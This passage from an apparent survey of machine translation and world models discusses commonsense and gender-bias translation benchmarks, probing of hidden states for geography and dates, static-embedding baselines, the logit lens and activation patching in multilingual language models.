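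A system can assign the right translation a higher probability than one particular wrong answer and still write something else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, therefore asked two bilingual experts to judge the translations that systems wrote. An ordinary transformer's translations made sense 64.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a network that had general training on text in many languages before it was trained on translations. The Chinese character 背 can mean "carry" or "recite", and the ordinary transformer wrote that schools require students to "recite school bags", while the other network had them carry the bags. On ordinary news, the two networks' BLEU scores were almost equal, at 25.9 and 26.2, so overall translation scores can hide a difference in how well systems handle sentences that depend on facts about the world.

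DiBiMT (Campolungo et al., 2022) tests the translation of ambiguous English words into Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. Each word comes with lists of good and bad translations. The test discards outputs that contain neither, and accuracy is the share of the rest that contain a good translation. *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that a small network scored only 15.3% on verbs translated into Italian. Training it on word senses raised this to 17.7%.

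Choosing at random between a good and a bad translation would produce higher scores than these, which suggests that the systems strongly favour a word's most common sense. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) attributes earlier systems' errors on DiBiMT to a bias against rare senses, and gives an example in which DeepL mistranslates "blaze" into Chinese while the language model BLOOMZ gets it right. Using one vector per word would lead to this bias, but a deep network could also have it if the less common sense was rare in its training data.

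### Professions and stereotypes

WinoMT tests translation systems on sentences in which relying on a common association often gives the wrong answer. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) assembled WinoMT's 3,888 English sentences, each mentioning two people, and had systems translate them into eight languages that mark gender. One sentence is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." In French, the developer should be *la développeuse*. To get this right, a system has to work out that "she" is the developer and then choose a form that goes against the stereotype. A program checks the gender of the word used to translate "developer."

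The collection includes 1,584 sentences that match stereotypes about professions and 1,584 that go against them. According to *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), earlier studies of English found that programs for resolving pronouns did much better when the answer matched the stereotype, and Stanovsky and colleagues found a similar bias in translation. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) made a German version of the test and found that the bias persisted in five translation systems and a general-purpose language model.

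A system that relied only on who did what in the sentence should do no better on stereotypical cases than on others. The bias is good evidence that word associations influence the output, but it doesn't rule out that the system also represents the situation. A network might correctly represent the developer as a woman and still write *le développeur* because that form is far more common.

### Current language models

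Most of these scores come from dedicated translation networks with well under a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger language models. Progress on the English schemas was fast. In a contest in July 2016, the best of four programs answered 58% of 60 pronoun problems correctly, according to the web page of *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by several of the challenge's organisers and their colleagues, declared the challenge beaten.

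The evidence for translation is less direct. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested four language models on He and colleagues' sentences. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write out their reasoning before they answer, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 do not. The paper scored the translations with COMET, which compares each one with a human translation. All four models averaged between 84.0 and 85.0, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

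But COMET doesn't count how often a model picked the right reading. One of the Chinese sentences says that orchard workers are harvesting. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "The orchard farmers are harvesting" and scored 77.5, while DeepSeek-V3 wrote that they "are currently harvesting the fruits" and scored 80.4. Both translations correctly identify who is harvesting, but the difference in wording changed the score by 2.9 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest model averages. A translation with one badly wrong word could also score well. All four models may have resolved nearly every ambiguity, or they may differ in ways that COMET misses.

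### Word association and remembered answers

If a current model translates both trophy sentences correctly, it may have used an association between words, or the answer may have been in its training data.

*Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a way to measure the pull of associations. It calls a word that occurs alongside an ambiguous word an attractor for the sense it occurs with. Near "spring", for example, "winter" would favour French *printemps*, the season, and "mattress" would favour *ressort*, the coil. One measure of the strength of an attractor w for a sense s is

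PPMI(w, s) = max(0, log [p(w, s) / (p(w) p(s))]),

where p(w, s) is how often the two occur together and p(w) p(s) is how often they would if they were unrelated. The pull of a whole sentence towards a sense is the average over its words.

This average ignores word order, so it is the same for "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and for the version with the two nouns swapped, although the French pronoun has to change. A system that translates many such pairs correctly is doing more than averaging associations, but it could still be using associations between longer patterns, which no simple count would reveal.

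Remembered answers are a particular problem with language models, which could repeat answers they have read, as Claude may have done with Bar-Hillel's example. Davis's 2020 page lists the trophy sentences with the French nouns and gives the correct pronoun for each. The sentences from He et al. have also been public for years.

Researchers have tried to get around this by changing the sentences. *WinoWhat* (2025) pairs WinoGrande sentences with paraphrases, which make it harder to rely on the exact wording. *CRoW* (2023) makes small changes to translations from He and colleagues' set and from Wino-X, and asks people to name the common knowledge that the wrong version violates. Translating a test into a language that lacks one also produces new sentences, but it can give the answer away. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes a sentence about a girl who ate fewer beans than meat because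 one of them filled her up. In English, the verb fits either food. In a machine translation into Estonian, the verb is singular and fits only the meat, so a model could answer from grammar alone.

A more radical change is to give a word a meaning it has never had. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) does this with a rule in the prompt, and the new meaning conflicts with the word's usual one. It tests GPT-5.5 and two Qwen models on Mandarin sentences. The researchers compare each translation with two reference translations, identical except that one uses the usual meaning and the other uses the supplied one. In both main experiments, the translations were on average closer to the reference with the supplied meaning.

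Neither a fixed vector for the word nor a memory of published translations can explain this result. It fits the contextual-meaning account well but gives less support to the world-model account, because the model only has to follow a rule about a word. If the new meaning makes the sentence absurd, as the paper's title suggests, a translator that relied on what is plausible in the world would tend to reject that meaning.

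### What a correct translation can settle

If a system correctly translates both sentences of a pair, over enough pairs, then the static-vector account doesn't explain how it translates. This is true whether the system used a crude pattern or a detailed model of suitcases, as long as the pairs are new to the system and the translations don't give away the answer.

The same success can't distinguish between the other two accounts. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (2024) similarly objects to Winograd schemas as a test of English, because a system can do well on them without a general ability to work out what pronouns refer to. To explain success on tests with stranger situations and less familiar objects, a defender of the contextual-meaning account would have to assume more and more patterns about what fits into what. A large enough set of these patterns starts to resemble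 knowledge of sizes, and then the two accounts differ mainly over whether the network also keeps a record of the particular trophy and suitcase in the sentence.

Failure is no easier to interpret than success, because it may come from missing knowledge, from knowledge that the network has but does not use, or from a bias such as one toward masculine pronouns. Emelin and Sennrich could distinguish some of these causes only because they also changed the network's training and erased individual words from its input.

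A model that writes out its reasoning can correctly state that the suitcase is too small for the trophy and still choose *elle* for some other reason. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, tested whether such reasoning determines the translation. They corrected errors in the reasoning that models wrote while translating English into seven languages, with changes that ranged from softening a faulty step to supplying the right one. Small corrections had little effect on the translations. Stronger ones fixed more of the reasoning errors but did not consistently improve the translations.

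## Probing word vectors and hidden states for facts about the world

If the reasoning that a model writes out is a poor guide to how it translates, researchers have to look at its hidden states. They usually do this with a probe, a simple function trained to compute a property, such as the latitude of Lyon, from those states. Some of the best-known evidence for world models in language models comes from probes, so the case for world models depends partly on what a successful probe can prove.

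### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs thousands of texts through a network whose parameters stay fixed, and saves the hidden state at one position and one layer for each text. These states form the rows of a matrix A. The true values of the property, such as latitudes and longitudes, form the rows of a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W. A common method, ridge regression, chooses the W that minimises

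‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error of the probe's predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples. λ sets the size of the penalty. The exact solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that were not used to train it.

The usual score is

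R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances between the true values and their average).

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

R² depends on squared distances, so large differences between items dominate it. For two cities in France and two in Kenya, for example, predictions can score a high R² even if they give each city its country's average latitude, or put the two cities in each country in the wrong north-south order.

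| City | True latitude | Country average | Cities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | 50.6 | 46.95 | 43.3 |
| Marseille | 43.3 | 46.95 | 50.6 |
| Nairobi | −1.3 | −2.65 | −4.0 |
| Mombasa | −4.0 | −2.65 | −1.3 |
| R² | | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The swapped predictions put Marseille north of Lille and still have an R² of 0.95, because nearly all the variation in this list is between France and Kenya. Predicted coordinates can therefore have a high R² even if they reflect little more than which country each place is in.

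### What the probe may have learned by itself

A flexible enough probe can learn a task that the network never learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always be number 17. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

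A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network was barely more accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorising random labels, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

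*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble tasks from natural language, because a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, presents them as one.

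A control task guards against memorisation by the probe. It can't show whether the network computed a property or received it with its input vectors, because a probe on static embeddings could be just as selective. It also can't show that later layers use the property.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the leading case for world models from probing. Gurnee and Tegmark took the idea of a world model as literally as possible and tried to extract an actual map. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each. They then trained linear probes to predict a location or a date from these hidden states. The table gives R² on held-out items for the smallest and largest models (7 billion and 70 billion parameters).

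| Data | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

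Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information whenever it processes a name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could produce a map even if the hidden states only recorded which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's average coordinates during training. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and checked where the probes put that country's places. They measured the error for each place as the share of all predicted positions that lay closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from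 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features, and say that it doesn't rule out features for other kinds of groups, such as regions that cross borders.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* concludes that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", but states that a map of space and time is not yet a model of causes and change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Li and colleagues thought more work was needed to show that the model had learned its map, because counts of which words occur together may already contain one.

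### Maps in word vectors

Louwerse and Zwaan reported in 2009 that language encodes geographical information, and in 2012 Louwerse and Benesh partly recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark note that such work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from word2vec vectors and from the representations of deeper language models. The work was partly motivated by Søgaard's argument from bilingual dictionaries, that the vector spaces of two languages might have similar shapes because both resemble the world. As a control, they retrained the probes with the coordinates shuffled among the cities and measured how much lower the error was with the real coordinates.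 With a linear probe, it was 50% lower for word2vec, 56% lower for the larger version of BERT and 36% lower for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec did best, at 67%. But no model was accurate. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, which is small enough to tell continents apart but gives Søgaard's argument only modest support.

Why word vectors should contain a map at all is the subject of Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from the observation that words for nearby things tend to occur together. More exactly, they assume that for two words i and j from a series such as months, years or places,

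P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j).

Here P(i, j) is how often the words occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs, and C is some function of the distance. May and June would then occur together more often than chance to the same degree as October and November. Karkada and colleagues show that this holds well for months and years in real text.

Word2vec and similar methods compress exactly these statistics. If the assumption holds for a series of years, and C falls off exponentially with distance, then the main components of the word vectors are waves:

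(a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₃ sin k₃x, …).

Here x is the year, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and the k's grow, so each wave oscillates faster than the last. The waves are also shifted and scaled to have an average of zero and a standard size. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these waves, and such a sum can approximate a straight line in x. Adding each faster wave makes the date more precise. So a probe can recover years from vectors based only on which words occur together. For months, which repeat every year, the slowest waves are a sine and a cosine, and the vectors lie on a circle.

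The shape survives even if one removes every sentence that mentions two months, because the season also affects many other words. "July" still shares neighbours such as "beach" with "August" and few with "January". Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in the hidden states of a large language model. This suggests that these simple statistics explain much of how the model represents time, although a model could well build something more on top of them.

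### The same test on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained the same kind of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark on static embeddings, a comparison they had not made. He used their places and historical figures, with the same division into training and test items, and averaged the vectors for names of several words. For places, R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For year of death, R² was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 with the same three embeddings, compared with 0.79 for Llama-2-7B. Fixed word vectors account for about half the variation on tens of thousands of items, far more than the earlier studies had led people to expect.

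An average of word vectors can't distinguish places with the same name, such as the 31 counties called Washington in the United States. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a static vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. Washington the state, the capital and the president each have their own article vector, which he calls an entity vector. The next table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have entity vectors. It also includes Pythia-2.8B, a smaller and weaker language model than Llama-2-7B.

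| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
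| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², entity vectors predict places as well as Pythia does, and they predict dates better than Pythia and as well as Llama-2. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's, which is 1,192 kilometres. The R² values for places can still match because R² squares the errors, which gives the largest ones much more weight. Pythia is usually closer but presumably makes some very large errors, perhaps where it confuses places that share a name.

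To find words that a probe on GloVe might rely on, Barenholtz ranked about 16,000 common words by how strongly their similarity to place names correlates with the places' longitude or latitude. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those further west are closer to the names of American universities. Names of places further south are closer to words such as "dengue" and "madagascar". Together, a name's similarities to these words give a fair idea of which part of the world it comes from, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

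### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz asked what accounts for Llama-2's large advantage over averaged word vectors. He built what he calls an oracle, which is given only the true country of each place and predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model in either study. An oracle given only the century of a person's death scored 1.00 after rounding. Both oracles score so high because nearly all the variation is between groups (countries or centuries), as with Lille and Nairobi.

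He then replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for that country, which discards the probe's information about where a place lies within its country. The score rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries raised the score for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. By this measure, the differences between the probe's predictions within a country added more error than they removed.

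Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no representation put people in a meaningful order, and no correlation was above 0.12 on the main test set. The language models therefore improve on GloVe mostly by better sorting places into countries and people into centuries. Word association supplies this kind of information, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people in one century share events.

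However, one of Barenholtz's own tests suggests that Llama-2's hidden states contain more information about position within a country than the correlation of 0.35 implies. He removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its overall R² was almost zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had probably neglected this finer information because getting the country right is enough for a nearly perfect score. When he also removed what GloVe or a similar static embedding could supply, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's hidden states thus contain some information about position within a country that static vectors don't, at least in linear form. This information might only identify which province a place is in.

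If a representation contains a map, a probe should also be able to locate places in regions left out of its training. Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, and every representation then did worse than a constant guess. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a harsh test of a linear probe. The Americas lie almost entirely outside the range of longitudes on the other continents, so there was little reason to expect the probe to extrapolate correctly. With periods of history left out instead, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static embeddings, so only the language models generalised to new periods, and only slightly.

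Llama-2's advantage over ordinary word vectors arises in the layers above its input embeddings. Averaging the input embeddings over the tokens of a name gave scores of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as ordinary word vectors, while the layers above raised the score to as much as 0.88. This partly meets Li and colleagues' condition that a world model be learned, since no linear function of the averaged embeddings does as well. But the entity vectors suggest that the layers may mainly identify which place or person a name stands for and retrieve what is usually associated with it.

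Barenholtz is clear about the limits of his comparison. The entity vectors are given the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also a source of the test data. He tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B. He also tested only what a probe can read, so his argument does not cover experiments that alter a model's internal state. His results convincingly establish his claim that accurate decoding of held-out items does not distinguish a world model from word association. He does not claim that language models have no world models.

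### What defenders of the map can reply

The revised version of Barenholtz's paper cites work from late September 2026, so probably no one has published a reply to it yet. But Gurnee and Tegmark's paper contains material that could be used in one.

Gurnee and Tegmark's most direct evidence that the model uses its representations of space and time comes from single neurons. They found one in Llama-2-7B that tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" and set the neuron to a series of fixed values. Changing this one neuron could change which decade the model predicted. They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these passages were all about climate. For the other, the word the model had to predict was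 often "Europe", for example after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in". For the two time neurons, the word was usually part of a song or album title.

A static embedding can't produce evidence like this, because it has no later layers that could use what it encodes. So the reply answers the objection that the model doesn't use what the probes found. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the map is coarse. A neuron that matters for tropical climates and for the word "Europe" is roughly what Barenholtz's word lists would lead us to expect, and the model may well be using a representation made up of regional associations.

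Another possible reply is that sorting by country cannot explain the results for places in the United States, where Llama-2-7B still reached 0.80. Sorting by state might explain much of that score, just as sorting by country does for the world. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole states, the error for the largest model rose from 0.12 to 0.19, so the model still held some information about where a missing state belongs. They suspect that the model stores position as a mesh with several levels of detail, and places each item by combining the nearest points at each level. On that view, sorting into countries is the coarse level of a map. The two sides would then differ less than their titles suggest, since both would accept that the hidden states sort places into groups and would disagree only about whether those groups are arranged correctly.

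Barenholtz's findings are also consistent with the opposite conclusion. On Søgaard's broad definition, GloVe has part of a world model if it contains half a map of the world, and the language models have a better one. But a definition that broad doesn't help decide between the accounts of translation.

### Probing models that translate

Translation seldom requires knowing a city's latitude, but it sometimes requires knowing its country. In "The mayor of Birmingham loves football", the French should be *football* if the city is in England and *football américain* if it is in Alabama. Coarse sorting is enough for this, so Barenholtz's deflationary result doesn't make the model less useful here. However, the entity vectors did so well because someone had already specified which Birmingham each one represented. A translator has to work that out from the rest of the text, and a static embedding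 of "Birmingham" blends the two cities just as an embedding of "bank" blends the word's two senses.

In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) tested whether the hidden states of translation networks capture the sense of an ambiguous noun. They gave a probe the hidden state at such a noun in a German sentence, together with the vector of a possible English or French translation, and trained it to judge whether the translation was right. For comparison, they trained the same probe on the noun's static embedding from the same network, which could at best reveal the noun's most common sense.

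| Input to the probe | German to English | German to French |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding of the noun | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Encoder's hidden state at the noun | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Decoder's hidden state when it writes the translation | 98.3% | 96.9% |

These figures are for a transformer, and an older type of network gave similar results. Accuracy was already well above the baseline after the first layer and kept rising. The probe was a small neural network, a kind that Hewitt and Liang found could memorise a great deal, and the same nouns occurred in training and testing. But the baseline could benefit from memorisation just as much and reached only 63% to 69%, so the gap must come from the surrounding words. An earlier study by Marvin and Koehn found no gain in higher layers, but its probe was trained on only 426 examples, compared with about 40,000 here.

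This is good evidence against the static-vector account and fits the contextual-meaning account well. It doesn't particularly support the world-model account, since any network that translates the noun correctly has to represent its sense. Given Barenholtz's findings, the baseline is also too weak, because it contains only the noun. To show that the network did more than collect associations, one would need to compare it with a probe given the static vectors of the whole sentence. In a sentence with "picnic" and "grassy", the average of those vectors would often be enough to identify the sense of "bank".

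The same care applies to tests of facts that the sentence doesn't state, such as whether the speakers are a doctor and a patient, which helps decide between *tu* and *vous*. Leaving out the word "doctor" is not enough, because related words such as "prescription" and "symptoms" would let a probe on static vectors detect the doctor. Barenholtz demonstrated this problem with emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had studied emotion representations in Claude with stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion or use a synonym. Barenholtz took similar stories about 12 emotions, averaged the static vectors of their words, and identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. This worked because the stories still contained words that usually appear with the forbidden word.

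A fact read from a translating model therefore supports the world-model account only to the extent that static vectors of the same text can't supply it. The two versions of the sentence about the woman and the company meet this standard if the baseline averages the static vectors, because the average is the same for both. A stricter baseline would keep the vectors in order, so a probe could learn that whoever comes just before "rich" has the money. To rule out that shortcut, the test needs sentences in which the money changes hands, or in which the rich party's name comes after a clause about somebody else. Researchers have probed models for facts of this kind in board games and short described scenes, where static vectors can supply much less of the answer.

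## Changing a word's meaning inside a translating model

Several groups have changed models' hidden states during translation, mostly of single words, to see whether the translation changes too. This tests whether a model uses what its hidden states contain, which probes can't show. For example, they replace what the model computed for "lemon" with what it computed for "book" and see which word it writes.

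This work grew out of a simpler method that only reads hidden states, and out of a dispute about whether a model translating French into Chinese uses English as an intermediate step.

### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

A network scores each token t by comparing the final hidden state h with a vector uₜ. The score uₜ · h multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the token's probability is

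P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / (the sum of exp(uₛ · h) over all tokens s).

A hidden state from a middle layer has the same length as the final one, so it fits into the same formula. This method, called the logit lens, gives the word the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Unlike a probe, it requires no training, so it can't have learned the answer by itself.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to the three sizes of Llama-2. Its training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly. For French, German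 and Russian, they dropped words that start like their English translations, such as *photographier*. They also had the models repeat words and fill gaps in sentences.

In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor "flower" had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. The table shows the pattern for the largest model, which has 80 layers.

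| Layers | Most probable version of the word | Entropy | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Neither | About 14 bits | About 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | Low | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would be about 15 bits if every token were equally likely, so the early layers predict almost nothing. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the token vectors, compared with how closely those vectors line up with each other. A low value means much of the hidden state doesn't affect which word the lens gives.

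The same detour through English appeared in Mistral-7B, a model from another company, and in translation into Estonian, which Llama-2 handles much worse. The detour was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, while most of the Russian words were not.

### English words or concepts that lean towards English

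Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no language but is closer to the English word than to the others, because the model learned mostly from English. A stronger interpretation is that the model translates *fleur* into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. They quote an Estonian news report along these lines, according to which the machine "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

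A toy example shows why the logit lens can't distinguish between these views. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers and the vocabulary only two tokens, "flower" with the vector (2, 1, 0) and 花 with the vector (−2, 1, 0). The first number separates English from Chinese, the second records the concept, and the third holds everything else, such as which language the prompt asks for. A middle-layer state of (0.5, 3, 8) gives "flower" a score of 4 and 花 a score of 2, so the lens turns a slight lean towards English into probabilities of 88% and 12%. The 8 doesn't affect either score, because both token vectors have a zero in that place. Later layers can still use the 8 to change the first number to −1, which raises the probability of 花 to 98%.

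The low token energy in the middle layers suggests that real hidden states are somewhat like this, with much of their content in directions that the lens can't detect. That fits the weaker claim, but the model might also use the English word. Ambiguous English words would make a better test. If a model translated French *rive* into German through the English word "bank", it should sometimes write *Bank*, the financial institution, instead of *Ufer*, the side of a river. A model that went through the concept shouldn't make this mistake.

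### Activation patching

Like a probe, the logit lens only reads hidden states. Activation patching moves them between two runs of the same model:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Run the model on a different prompt, the target prompt, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state at the corresponding position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probabilities of the next token.

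If the output changes from "lemon" to "book", the later layers must be using something in the saved state. It is harder to tell what they are using, because patching replaces 4,096 numbers at once in the smallest Llama-2 model, and any of them could be responsible.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to study word translation in this model. In one example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt begins with five example translations. They first patched the final position, the quotation mark that opens the translation, one layer at a time. The table shows which answer became the most probable across 200 pairs of prompts.

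| Layer patched | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, from the target prompt | Chinese, from the target prompt |
| 12–16 | *limone* | Lemon, from the target prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |
| 17–31 | *libro* | Book, from the source prompt | Italian, from the source prompt |

The answer *limone* is the most informative, because it is the correct answer to neither prompt. By about layer 12, the hidden state at the quotation mark specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain a concept. Attention heads in later layers then bring in the concept from the French word for "lemon", which is still in the target prompt. The patch therefore changes the language but not the concept.

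Before layer 12, this position seems to hold nothing specific to the translation task. Dumas and colleagues tested this by inserting states from prompts that had the same format but paired random words in random languages. Doing so in layers 0 to 11 did not harm the translation, so the model must determine the output language in later layers.

To change the concept but keep the output language, the researchers patched the last token of the word to be translated, the French word for "lemon". In a given layer and all later ones, they replaced the model's state at that token with its state at the German word for "book". The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. After layer 15, the final position no longer draws on the French word, so changing it makes no difference.

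### Averaging a concept over several languages

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have one representation of "book" for all languages and a separate way of expressing it in each. Alternatively, it may have a separate representation of "book" for each language and a mechanism for each ordered pair of languages that converts one representation into the other. With ten languages, the first design needs ten ways of expressing a concept, while the second needs 90 conversion mechanisms.

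Dumas and colleagues distinguish between them by averaging. Suppose that the hidden state for a concept C in language ℓ is a sum, z_C + z_ℓ, with one part for the concept and one for the language. The average over k languages is then

z_C + (z_ℓ₁ + z_ℓ₂ + … + z_ℓₖ) / k,

which leaves the concept intact and blurs only the language. If each language had its own unrelated state for "book", the average would be a mixture that might not mean anything, and translation should get worse.

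They averaged the states for the same concept from five prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging five prompts for a single language pair, with different example words in each, didn't help. They compare the effect to a majority vote, where the other languages correct a word that the model represents poorly in one language. The same improvement appeared in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya 23, which Cohere trained to be multilingual.

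This is good evidence for a shared representation, with one weakness. Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so one of the averaged states came from the Chinese word itself, which could explain part of the gain. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers used no English source prompts and inserted the averaged state into a prompt asking for an English definition. Judged by similarity to dictionary definitions, the model's definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better. The model can therefore use the averaged state for more than looking up a translation.

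### From "seelik" to "moulin"

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, used the same method to find out when shared concepts develop during training. They illustrate it with a prompt that asks for the French translation of Estonian *seelik* ("skirt"). Normally the answer should be *jupe*. To change it, the researchers take these steps:

1. They give the model a prompt that asks for Spanish *molino* ("mill") in English, and save the hidden states at the last token of *molino*.
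2. They do the same with the Polish word for "mill" in a prompt that asks for Russian.
3. They average the saved states layer by layer.
4. They run the Estonian-to-French prompt and replace the hidden states at the last token of *seelik* with the averages, from a middle layer onwards.

The model then writes *moulin*, the French word for "mill". Neither prompt that supplied the states contained any French or Estonian. The model must therefore have both a representation of "mill" that Spanish and Polish share and a way to produce the French word from it.

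Körner and colleagues ran the main experiments on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, using 26 versions saved at successive points in its training. The experiments used 256 pairs of concepts, drawn from 398 nouns, with English, Russian or Chinese as the output language. An answer counted as correct only if the whole word matched the expected translation. The baseline was how accurately the model translated the same concept between the same two languages in an ordinary translation.

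| Source of the inserted states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over many language pairs, excluding English and both languages in the target prompt | As good as ordinary translation or better, for most language pairs |
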